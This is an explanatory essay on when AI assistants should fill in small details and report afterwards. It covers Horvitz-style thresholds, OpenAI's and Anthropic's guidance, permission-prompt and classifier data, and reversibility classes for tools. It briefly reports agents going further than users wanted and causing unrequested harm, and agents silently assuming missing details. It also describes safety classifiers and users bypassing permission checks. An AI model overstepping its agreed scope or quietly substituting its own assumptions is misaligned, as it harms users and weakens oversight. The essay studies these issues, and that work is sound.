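# Undo and after-the-fact disclosure when an AI assistant makes small choices for its user

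## What does it mean for an assistant to act first and tell the user afterwards?

Act-then-disclose is a way for an AI assistant to settle small matters that its user left open. The assistant makes a choice without asking, then tells the user what it chose and how to change it. The practice matters most for assistants that use tools, which are programs that let a language model read a mailbox, edit a file or book a ticket. These assistants have side effects, meaning changes beyond the reply itself, such as a sent email or a deleted file. A poor choice in a mailbox stays there until somebody fixes it, so it can cause more trouble than a clumsy sentence in a reply.

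Suppose a user tells an assistant to clear out the promotional email and arrange a call this week with a colleague, Dana. A human secretary would just do it, but the request leaves at least three things open. A shop's sale notice is plainly promotional, but a receipt with a discount code at the bottom may not be, nor may a newsletter the user reads every Friday. "Clear out" could mean deleting messages or archiving them, which removes them from the inbox but keeps them. And the user's and Dana's calendars may share five free half-hours, so the assistant has to pick one.

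### Four ways to settle an open detail

The assistant can ask before it changes anything, often through a permission prompt, which requests the user's approval for an action. It can act and tell, for example by archiving the messages, booking Thursday at ten, and reporting both choices with a way to reverse them. It can act and keep a log without drawing the user's attention to it, so that a user who wonders where a message went can look it up. Or it can act silently, as every assistant constantly does with details nobody wants to hear, such as the order in which it opened the messages.

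Engineers drew much the same distinctions long before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles that sets out ten levels of automation. On the lowest four levels the human decides and the computer gives increasing help with the options. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. It always tells the human what it did at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so at level 9 only if it decides that the human should know. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

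| Option | What happens to the promotional email | Level on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The user answers a question before any message moves | 5 |
| Act and tell | The messages move, and the user gets a report | 7 |
| Act and keep a record | The messages move, and the user can look up which | 8 |
| Act silently | The messages move, and the user hears nothing | 9 or 10, where the computer decides against telling |

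Sheridan and Verplank's levels fit present assistants closely but not perfectly. No level has the computer never tell the user what it did; silence is only one possible result of letting the computer decide whether to tell. That is a fair description of present assistants, which decide case by case what to mention. Level 6 comes nearest to delayed execution, where the assistant holds an action briefly so that the user can cancel it before it takes effect.

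Act-then-disclose also needs an undo path, which the scale leaves out. An undo path is the steps, permissions and saved information that let the user or the assistant take the choice back. A computer at level 7 must report what it did, but the human may be unable to do anything about it.

A single task can involve choices at several levels. An assistant might reasonably ask the user about the Friday newsletter, archive the sale notices and report it afterwards, and never mention the order in which it worked. It is therefore more useful to assign a level to each choice than to the whole assistant, since one setting for everything will be wrong for some choices in almost any task.

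### What makes a choice low-risk

The usual advice is that an assistant should ask about risky choices and make the others without asking. But "low-risk" can refer to four separate properties: how bad an error would be, how likely an error is, whether the user can undo the choice, and whether the choice affects anyone else.

These come apart easily. Say the assistant archives an airline's message because the top half advertises hotel deals. The bottom half moves the user's flight forward by three hours. The message is intact, and one click returns it to the inbox, but the user finds it after the plane has left. The choice was fully reversible and it did real harm, because undoing it restores the message and does not restore the hours in which the user had not seen it. Now say the assistant permanently deletes a notice of a sale that ended two years ago. Nobody can get that message back, and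 nobody will want to. So reversibility cannot stand in for the other three properties, although designers are tempted to treat it that way because software can check it more easily than it can check harm. (Whether a choice really is reversible also takes more than the presence of an undo button.)

An assistant that makes many small choices together can be likely to get at least one wrong, even when each choice is very likely to be right. For example, an assistant might sort 400 messages with a 99 percent chance of sorting each one correctly. It will misplace four on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 98 percent. It therefore makes sense to ask how bad the worst mistake in the batch could be and whether the user would spot it.

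The call with Dana differs from the email in the last property, because the user can't reverse all of its effects alone. Archiving touches only the user's own mailbox, while an invitation also lands in Dana's calendar, and Dana may decline another meeting to make room for it. The user can cancel the call and restore the calendar, but that doesn't undo what Dana has already done in response. A bad time slot is still a minor error, and a likely enough one, since calendars rarely show that someone hates early calls.

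### OpenAI's rules on scope and side effects

Developers have begun to write down how they want their models to handle such choices. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does so in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the two relevant rules to September 2025, when the company added principles for agents that can act in the world.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) allows an assistant to act without asking only within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The assistant and user must share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money and time spent, data accessed), and when it must pause for approval. The assistant may not go beyond this scope, even when doing so seems to serve the user. Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new scope.

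Two of OpenAI's examples show different ways to set an assistant's scope. In one, a user asks for a business trip to London with everything booked through a saved account. Before booking, the assistant checks a short list with the user: flights from San Francisco, which it will assume should be non-stop, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000, and all reservations within 24 hours. Checking these at the start saves many questions later. In the other example, a programmer has switched on a setting that applies code changes automatically and asks for a memory leak to be fixed. Because of that setting, the assistant can act then disclose, changing the code in the editor first and explaining the changes afterwards.

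OpenAI also warns against scopes that are too tight. Users who must repeatedly confirm trivial actions may fall into the habit of "automatically confirming all requests", a decline in attention called approval fatigue. OpenAI gives this as a reason for the design but provides no data. Evidence on approval fatigue belongs under the question of when acting first is better than asking.

The other rule is that the assistant should keep side effects within the scope to a minimum, especially irreversible ones, and favor approaches that are easy to reverse. OpenAI adds that an approach the assistant can easily reverse on its own is better than one that leaves the user with work to do. Before an irreversible step, the assistant should consider backing up the current state, trying a dry run, and writing down what it did and how to reverse or mitigate it. Where the user's preferences remain unclear,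 it may make reasonable assumptions, so long as the result would be acceptable under any plausible reading of the request. Archiving meets that test in the email errand, because a user who meant "delete" loses very little if the messages are archived, while a user who meant "archive" could lose a lot if they were deleted. A reversible default is an option that an assistant chooses for this kind of reason when the user has not specified one.

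Surprisingly, the assistant in OpenAI's own email example is meant to ask before acting, even though it has found a reversible option. A user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional messages. In the approved reply, the assistant proposes archiving the messages instead of deleting them, offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and asks whether that sounds good. In the disapproved reply, it starts unsubscribing and deleting in bulk.

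The wording of the request in OpenAI's example suggests two reasons for asking first. Unlike archiving, unsubscribing is hard to undo and sends a signal to outside companies. The user also said "delete", so an assistant that archived instead would be departing from an instruction rather than filling a gap. In the errand with Dana's call, the user said only "clear out", and archiving falls within the ordinary meaning of those words. On this reading, OpenAI's example is compatible with archiving first and reporting afterwards in that errand, but does not endorse it. A cautious developer could read the example as a model for asking before any bulk change to a mailbox.

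### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI has since replaced that text. Its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to either rule, but a larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version groups its guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

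The most important change here is that the Model Spec's side-effects rule has moved from root level, where neither users nor developers can override it, to user level, where either can do so explicitly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the move from the changelog, along with clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the demotion, though he passes on an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it changes little in practice given what users could already do. That seems right for small choices, because the older rule already applied within a scope that the user agreed to, so a user who wanted old promotions deleted outright could always have said so. A root-level rule still requires the model to treat side effects as real, even in what looks like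 a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

The scope rule remains in recognizable form. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the London trip example still has its limits of $4,000 and 24 hours, and that the model still may not exceed them for the user's own good. It also describes a user who authorizes the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The model may make these payments, even though they are hard to recover and involve another party, because the user agreed to them in advance. It must stop if the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, because fraud is then more likely even if the amount and the action are the same.

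A food order in the new version is a harder case for acting first and telling the user afterwards. The user tells the model to find chicken pad thai nearby and order it if it costs under $20. An old order confirmation in the available context mentions a severe peanut allergy. thezvi reproduces the three replies that OpenAI grades. The good one asks, before ordering, whether to add a note about the allergy. One bad reply orders without mentioning it. The other adds the note and tells the user that it ordered the dish without peanuts. OpenAI still rejects that reply for ignoring "contextual integrity", the principle that information should be shared only in ways that fit the setting where the person disclosed it. The user had told one restaurant about the allergy, and the model passed that information to a different one. thezvi thinks pad thai is a poor choice of dish because it normally comes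 with peanuts, but he accepts the broader point. An assistant would make the same mistake if it told Dana that Tuesday is impossible because of a clinic appointment, and Dana would still know about the appointment after the assistant reported this to the user.

OpenAI gives the model more latitude when its choices have no effect outside the conversation. Infobae reports that a model helping to compare job offers may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets a similar general aim for agentic work: the model should fill in details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. These sources describe intended behavior, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI acknowledges its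 current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the guidelines.

### Anthropic's preference for judgment

By contrast, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. It keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be so severe that predictability becomes critical, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation, and few choices about promotional email meet any of these conditions.

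Claude gets advice on reading a request instead of an agreed scope. It should interpret what the user asks for "neither too literally nor too liberally" and respect background standards the user might not think to mention, such as staying in the programming language already in use. In the mailbox example, too literal a reading would clear only the messages that the mail program has labeled as promotions, and too liberal a reading would unsubscribe the user from everything. If the archive already holds thousands of old sale notices, the user has a habit of archiving them, and Claude can follow it without asking. Askell and colleagues also say that a model that notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about should point them out, but not necessarily fix them. OpenAI's scope rule leads to much the same result, since extra repairs would need approval.

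The two companies give different weight to the drawbacks of stopping to ask. OpenAI wants to avoid needless questions, but in agentic work with unclear goals it tells the model to err on the side of caution and minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Askell and colleagues say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe and that too much caution is as real a risk as harm. The difference grows with the length of the task. If an assistant stops at nine in the morning to ask whether to archive or delete something and gets its answer at five, it has lost a day over a choice the user could have reversed in seconds.

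Observers disagree about whether the OpenAI and Anthropic documents are converging. CNA thinks OpenAI's five values echo Anthropic's written constitution. According to thezvi, the contrast has, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still writes principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. They can both be right, since CNA is describing the document's form and thezvi its content. For a user with an overfull inbox, the practical difference is that rules are easier to check than judgment. Anyone can see whether an assistant spent more than $4,000 or worked past its 24 hours, but it is harder to tell whether it used good judgment about the Friday newsletter. Askell and colleagues concede this, listing predictability, transparency and ease of evaluation among the things that relying on judgment gives up.

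## When is acting first better than asking?

Sheridan and Verplank's levels list an assistant's options but don't explain how to choose between them. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to balance needless questions against avoidable mistakes, but neither offers a formula. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published one in 1999 for a program that read a user's email and offered to fill in the calendar.

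### Horvitz's thresholds

The program, LookOut, was an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* uses it to show how a person and an automated agent can share a task. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment for the user to correct and save.

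The right move depends on that probability, p, and on how well each outcome would suit the user. Horvitz rates each outcome from 0 to 1 and calls the rating its utility, u. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two ratings, weighted by how likely the user is to want the service:

Act: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Do nothing: p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

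The system should take whichever option has the higher value. To find where the two cross, let *gain* be what acting adds when the user wants the service, which is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). Let *loss* be what acting takes away when the user doesn't want it, which is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The options are equally good when p × gain = (1 − p) × loss, so the threshold is:

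p* = loss / (loss + gain)

Above this probability the system should act, and below it the system should do nothing.

Asking is a third option with ratings of its own. Horvitz expects a needless question to be better than an unwanted action, and a question before a wanted action to be worse than simply doing it. The same formula then gives one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. The ratings in this table are invented:

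| Option | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Asking instead of doing nothing has a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14 percent. Acting instead of asking has a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83 percent. The system should therefore do nothing below 14 percent, ask between 14 and 83 percent, and act above 83 percent.

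An undo path changes only the table's rating for an unwanted action. If the user can easily reverse the action, that rating might rise from 0.2 to 0.6, which lowers the threshold for acting from 83 percent to 50. Horvitz makes the general point that a system can act on weaker evidence when a wrong action does less damage. The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is worse for someone deep in other work, so the system should be surer before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which is a reason to act instead of doing nothing.

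LookOut's actions were mild, since no appointment went into the calendar until the user saved it. LookOut also had to guess whether the user wanted help at all. A user who asks for a call with Dana has already said they want help, but it is still uncertain whether they would be happy with Thursday at ten. So p becomes the probability that the assistant has picked an acceptable option. Doing nothing would leave the task unfinished, so only the threshold between asking and acting matters.

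### The same comparison in seconds

Ratings between 0 and 1 are hard to estimate, but most people have some feel for time. The following figures are all invented. The assistant picks an unacceptable option 5 percent of the time. A question costs the user 20 seconds, and reading a notice afterwards costs 3. An error that the user undoes costs 30 seconds, while one that the user doesn't notice in time costs 600. The user notices 80 percent of errors in time. The average cost of acting and telling is then:

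0.05 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 600) + 3 = 10.2 seconds

That is about half the cost of asking, but the result depends on the undo path and on the user's attention.

| Situation | Act and tell | Ask | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | 10.2 seconds | 20 seconds | Act and tell |
| Undo is impossible, so every error costs 600 | 33 seconds | 20 seconds | Ask |
| The user notices only 30 percent of errors | 24.5 seconds | 20 seconds | Ask |

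Even in the first row, errors that the user misses account for 6 of the 10.2 seconds, and errors that the user undoes account for only 1.2. A clearer notice could therefore save much more time than a faster undo button. If the user notices fewer than about 46 percent of errors, asking takes less time than acting first.

Horvitz's formula gives the same answers in the form of thresholds. If the user can undo the choice, the assistant should act when it is more than 88 percent sure that the choice is acceptable. If the user can't undo it, the assistant needs to be more than 97 percent sure.

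An average can hide a rare disaster, such as the airline message that the assistant archived as an advertisement. Suppose one error in 100 makes the user miss a flight and lose eight hours that undo can't recover. This adds about 14 seconds to the average time lost by acting, so asking is again the better choice, even though the other 99 errors are as harmless as before.

A question can also take up more than 20 seconds of the user's time. If it arrives while they are doing something else, it can disrupt them for much longer than it takes to answer. Horvitz found that users wanted time to read a message before accepting help with it, and more time for longer messages, so LookOut waited before offering help.

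### Whether users read what they approve

So far the calculations assume that a question gets a considered answer. Suppose instead that the action is irreversible and the user's answer catches only half of the assistant's errors. Asking then costs 20 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 600 = 35 seconds, slightly more than the 33 seconds for acting without asking. (A user who doesn't read the question also spends less than 20 seconds on it, so in practice the comparison could go either way.)

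Much of the evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which runs commands on a developer's computer. Users approved 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93 percent. Neither figure by itself shows that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97 percent of the commands if 97 percent of them were fine.

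A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study was measuring. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary permission prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, judges each action and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

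Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different stages. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they might have missed the command at any stage.

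The testers may also have been less careful than developers on a real project, because they worked in a mock environment and had no files of their own to lose. Even so, developers would have to do much better than 13.6 percent for their review to be reliable.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its earlier post gives a less favorable figure for the classifier, which missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In that post, Anthropic also concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It has since improved the classifier, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

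Data from real use support the experiment's result, though less firmly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

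These results are about dangerous commands, and it takes some expertise to see that a line of code will delete the wrong thing. Users may give better answers than the testers did when the question is a small personal one that needs no expertise, such as whether they want a call at ten on Thursday. The experiment also doesn't show that people read notices after the fact. Someone who clicks through 50 prompts without looking may also ignore a message that arrives after the action. Auto mode doesn't depend on the user's attention because a model does the checking, but act-then-disclose still relies on the user to notice a bad choice.

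Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. The gap doesn't reflect attention alone, since plans may be wrong more often than single commands, and users may reject a plan in order to improve it. But when users review a plan, they are deciding what they want done, which they know better than the assistant does, so one question about a plan may be more useful than dozens about its steps.

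### What users do when they can choose

OpenAI warns about users confirming prompts out of habit, but many users go further and respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. An assistant that asks too often may therefore get less supervision than one that asks rarely.

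Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced Claude Code users let it act without asking more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40 percent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 percent, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

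Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the rise in interruptions as small. Switching off approvals may itself explain part of the rise, because users can then correct the assistant only by interrupting it, and a long automatic turn leaves more room for something to go wrong. People who stay for 750 sessions probably also trusted the product more to begin with. Still, the figures suggest that many people who know the tool well prefer to correct it afterwards, at least for code, where version control usually makes that easy.

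Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has tried to cut interruptions with its own classifier. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews. When it blocks an action, it normally sends an explanation to the agent rather than the user, and the agent often finds a safer way to continue, so only about 7 percent of chats involve any interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had earlier seen roughly 40 percent of actions blocked. These percentages count different things (reviewed actions, chats, and all actions within an organization), so they don't measure how much the classifier reduced interruptions. They also don't measure how many harmful actions got through.

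### Agents that ask and agents that assume

Asking the user fewer questions helps only if the assistant guesses the missing details well. Researchers have tested this by leaving details out of a task and comparing agents that ask for them with agents that guess.

Asking generally produces better work. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a coding system with a separate component for spotting missing information solved 69.4 percent of underspecified tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for a standard single agent. Some of that gain may come from the more elaborate system rather than the answers it received. The benefit depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification raises task completion by about 15 percentage points when the goal is missing or ambiguous. When the missing detail is a rule about how to do the task, completion rises by only 1.2 points and compliance with the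 rule by 4.5 points. An agent can finish the task without knowing the rule, but it may break the rule without the user noticing.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They removed details from the questions in three sets of research tasks and gave both versions to three agents. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gaps. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, and rarely asked. The reports became less useful for the original question, but their citations supported the claims as well as before. A reader could therefore get a well-sourced answer to a different question without any sign of a problem.

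In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that hadn't noticed a gap. This is only a correlation, and Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mainly notice serious gaps. Their experiment also ended with the first report, so no user could read the assumption and correct it. It therefore tested only disclosure without correction, and there is little reason to expect that to help.

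Leaving out the user's preferences, such as the format or the criteria for a comparison, did less damage than leaving out the question's scope or technical terms. This supports acting first on small matters of preference. The evidence is limited, though, because only 150 of the rewritten questions left out a preference, compared with 477 that left out the scope.

Asking more questions doesn't always improve the work. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's working context with irrelevant information. *CONTRA* (2026) criticizes an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, for asking many questions that the task didn't require. ClarifyGPT writes several versions of a program and asks about differences in how they behave, but the user doesn't always care about those differences.

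### Errors that spread

A wrong assumption takes longer to fix when later steps depend on it. *CONTRA* gives this as a reason for coding agents to ask before they build on a guess. In the worked example, suppose that ten later steps rely on the assistant's choice and each takes another 30 seconds to redo. Undoing an error then takes 330 seconds instead of 30, and the average time lost by acting and telling rises from 10.2 seconds to 22.2. Asking now loses slightly less time, even though the choice is still reversible and the user still notices 80 percent of errors.

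In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses value as a task proceeds. They removed a piece of information from a task and supplied it when the agent was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40 percent of cases. Learning it at the 10 percent point raised this to 78 percent, almost as good as having it from the start. Learning it at the 30 percent point raised it only to 50 percent, and by 70 percent of the way through the information no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost value more slowly.

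The results from Gulati and colleagues are less consistent than their summary suggests, which says that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. On their software repair tasks, agents that learned the goal 90 percent of the way through still succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for agents that never learned it. On a set of simulated office tasks, when the agent learned the goal made no reliable difference. Asking also carried no penalty and the answers were always correct, so the results show the most that asking could help.

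Agents given a chance to ask didn't use it well. In 100 office sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through and Claude asked its first halfway through. By then, much of the work may already have been based on a guess. Newer models may do better.

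*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies how often an agent should stop for confirmation. Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise existing agents. After an error, people usually went back through the steps to find where it began, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything that followed. Based on this, the researchers wrote a formula for the expected time between one check and the next. It adds the time needed to confirm the work to the time needed to find each possible error and redo the work, weighted by the error's probability. A program then works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected time. In their five-step example, the first two steps are the least reliable. Once the user has verified the first step, the program schedules checks after the second and third, then lets the agent run to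 the end.

In a study with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, checks along the way cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5 percent, compared with a single check at the end. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29 percent less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2 percent less, and tasks with late errors took 4.5 percent longer. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

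The study's setup made checking more useful than it would be on an ordinary mailbox errand. The simulated agent got each step right 87.5 to 93 percent of the time, so it had only about a one-in-three chance of finishing a whole task without an error, and participants met an error in six of their seven trials. With a more reliable agent, checks would catch fewer errors. Participants were also already sitting in front of the agent, whereas a user who had gone to do something else would have to stop and come back.

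There is little evidence on how often people notice mistakes, but in the first part of the study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials even though their job was to check the result. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings in which the agent had, for instance, picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. That choice isn't plainly wrong, and the small choices an assistant makes for its user often won't be either. The 80 percent in the worked example may be too high for a busy user who isn't looking for errors.

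### Decisions that users want to make themselves

Some users want to make a choice themselves even when the assistant would choose just as well. A person who asks for a table for an anniversary dinner may enjoy picking the restaurant, or may feel that the gesture means less if software picks the restaurant. A model that counts only seconds lost to errors leaves out this preference, but it is easy to add. In the worked example, asking takes 9.8 seconds more of the user's time than acting, so an assistant should ask anyone who would give up ten seconds to make the choice themselves.

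There is some evidence that people like to be consulted. In the user studies in *Curiosity by Design* (2025), participants strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked about vague requests before answering. But they were judging single exchanges, and they might like the questions less after twenty of them. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted frequent checks when planning a trip, but only a final check when adding groceries to a cart. Yet agents often made mistakes on the grocery task, and intermediate checks cut its completion time by about 17 percent, the largest percentage saving of the three tasks. Users can say which decisions matter to them but may misjudge where an assistant is likely to fail.

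LookOut let users set their own thresholds for asking and acting. It offered only one service, so one pair of thresholds was enough. An assistant that handles a whole mailbox and calendar would need separate settings for different kinds of choice. A user who cares about meeting times could have the assistant ask before every booking, but let it archive old sale notices whenever it is fairly sure.

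## What must be true for a choice to be reversible?

In the worked example, the better choice between acting first and asking depended on whether the user could undo a mistake. An assistant therefore needs to know before it acts whether undo will work. An undo button is weak evidence of this, because it may restore a message without its label, or cancel a meeting after a colleague has already given up another meeting to attend it.

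### Three conditions for exact restoration

Restoration means returning the affected thing to the state it was in before the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint about AI agents, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The party undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
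- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Archived mail comes closest to meeting all three conditions. An archived Gmail message still appears in searches, as Obodda (2026) explains in *Decide Whether to Delete or Archive in Google Mail*. According to Microsoft, Outlook's phone apps never empty the archive automatically, and the user can move a message back at any time. Nobody else sees the change. But the record can still be incomplete. If the archive already holds thousands of old sale notices and the assistant adds 400 more without keeping a list, every message is still there, but the user may have no easy way to tell which 400 the assistant moved.

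Deleted mail meets the conditions only for a limited time. According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, a deleted message stays in the trash for 30 days and is then permanently deleted. If an organization manages the account, an administrator can still restore the message for another 25 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. During that period a full record exists, but the user lacks the authority to restore it. The administrator's tool doesn't restore deleted labels, and messages may take several days to reappear. After day 55, even Google can't restore them.

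Google's *Gmail messages are missing* warns that emptying the trash by hand deletes its contents permanently, so the user can also lose the 30-day recovery period at once. An assistant that took "clear out the promotional email" to include emptying the trash would be unable to undo its deletions.

The record needed to undo an action usually has to exist before the assistant acts. *CoAgent* (2026), which deals with several agents working on the same systems, gives the example of deleting a database. Once the command has run, there is nothing left to rebuild the data from. The paper also treats sent mail and completed payments as actions that no amount of preparation can make reversible.

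The invitation to Dana doesn't meet the condition on outside effects. The user can delete the event, which also removes it from the guests' calendars, according to Google's *Delete an event*. But Dana has already received the invitation, and that breaks the condition even if she hasn't read it. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, puts such effects in a separate category, "agent-reversible". The software can restore the agent's own state, but other people may already have seen what the agent did.

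### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples in the last column are not theirs.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act without asking | Searching the inbox for sale notices |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify | Archiving the notices and keeping a list |
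| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Reserving a room that has a small cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access also belong here | Ask each time | Letting Dana edit the user's calendar |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act autonomously | Emailing Dana |

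Act-then-disclose is the suggested policy only for R1. R2 involves compensation, a further action that makes up for the first without undoing it. Waghmare and Sufi want the user to accept the remaining difference in advance, because the user may not find a refund adequate even if the assistant does.

Waghmare and Sufi put any message intended for outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it later. The policy for R4 allows the action if the user explicitly authorizes it. When a notification is only a by-product of another change, they classify the change and ignore the notification. They concede that the boundary between the two needs clearer guidance, and the calendar invitation for Dana's call could fall on either side. Even if it belongs in R4, the user authorized an invitation by asking for the call. The user left only the time open, and the assistant can compensate for a bad time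 by sending a new one. The classes describe whole actions, but an assistant filling in details often needs to judge how reversible a single detail is.

An action is classed by its worst effect, and an unfamiliar action counts as R4. A saved copy can move an action into R1, but only if the software confirms the copy before acting. The class can also depend on the options chosen within a command. Suppose the assistant makes room for Dana's call by deleting a weekly meeting from Google Calendar. A single deleted occurrence goes to the trash for 30 days, but Google says that nobody can restore events deleted with the "This and following events" option.

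### How many tools qualify

Waghmare and Sufi also drafted a registry that assigns a class to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models. They labeled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, only about 15 percent got R1, which lets an assistant act first and tell the user afterwards, and more than half got R4.

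A review of 150 of these tools casts doubt on many of the labels. The reviewer rated 148 and left two unrated for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. Agreement was lowest for the 31 tools labeled R1, all of which were in the sample. The reviewer kept one at R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4.

The reviewer, Sufi, was one of the two authors and worked with an AI assistant. He approved the AI's proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. Some of the proposals were wrong. In one, the AI rated a browser tool harmless because it had missed an option that writes to a file. AI also helped draft the registry. The match rate therefore doesn't measure how accurate the registry is, or how often two independent people would agree. Some of the disagreement came from the definitions, since a reviewer who counts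 every possible notification as an outside effect will put more tools in higher classes.

The count of 31 is also a poor guide to how many choices an assistant could safely make reversible. It includes each tool once, regardless of how often anyone uses it. The registry labels each tool by its broadest effect, so a tool that can both archive and delete would get the label for deleting. Developers can also lower some of the labels by adding a reliable backup.

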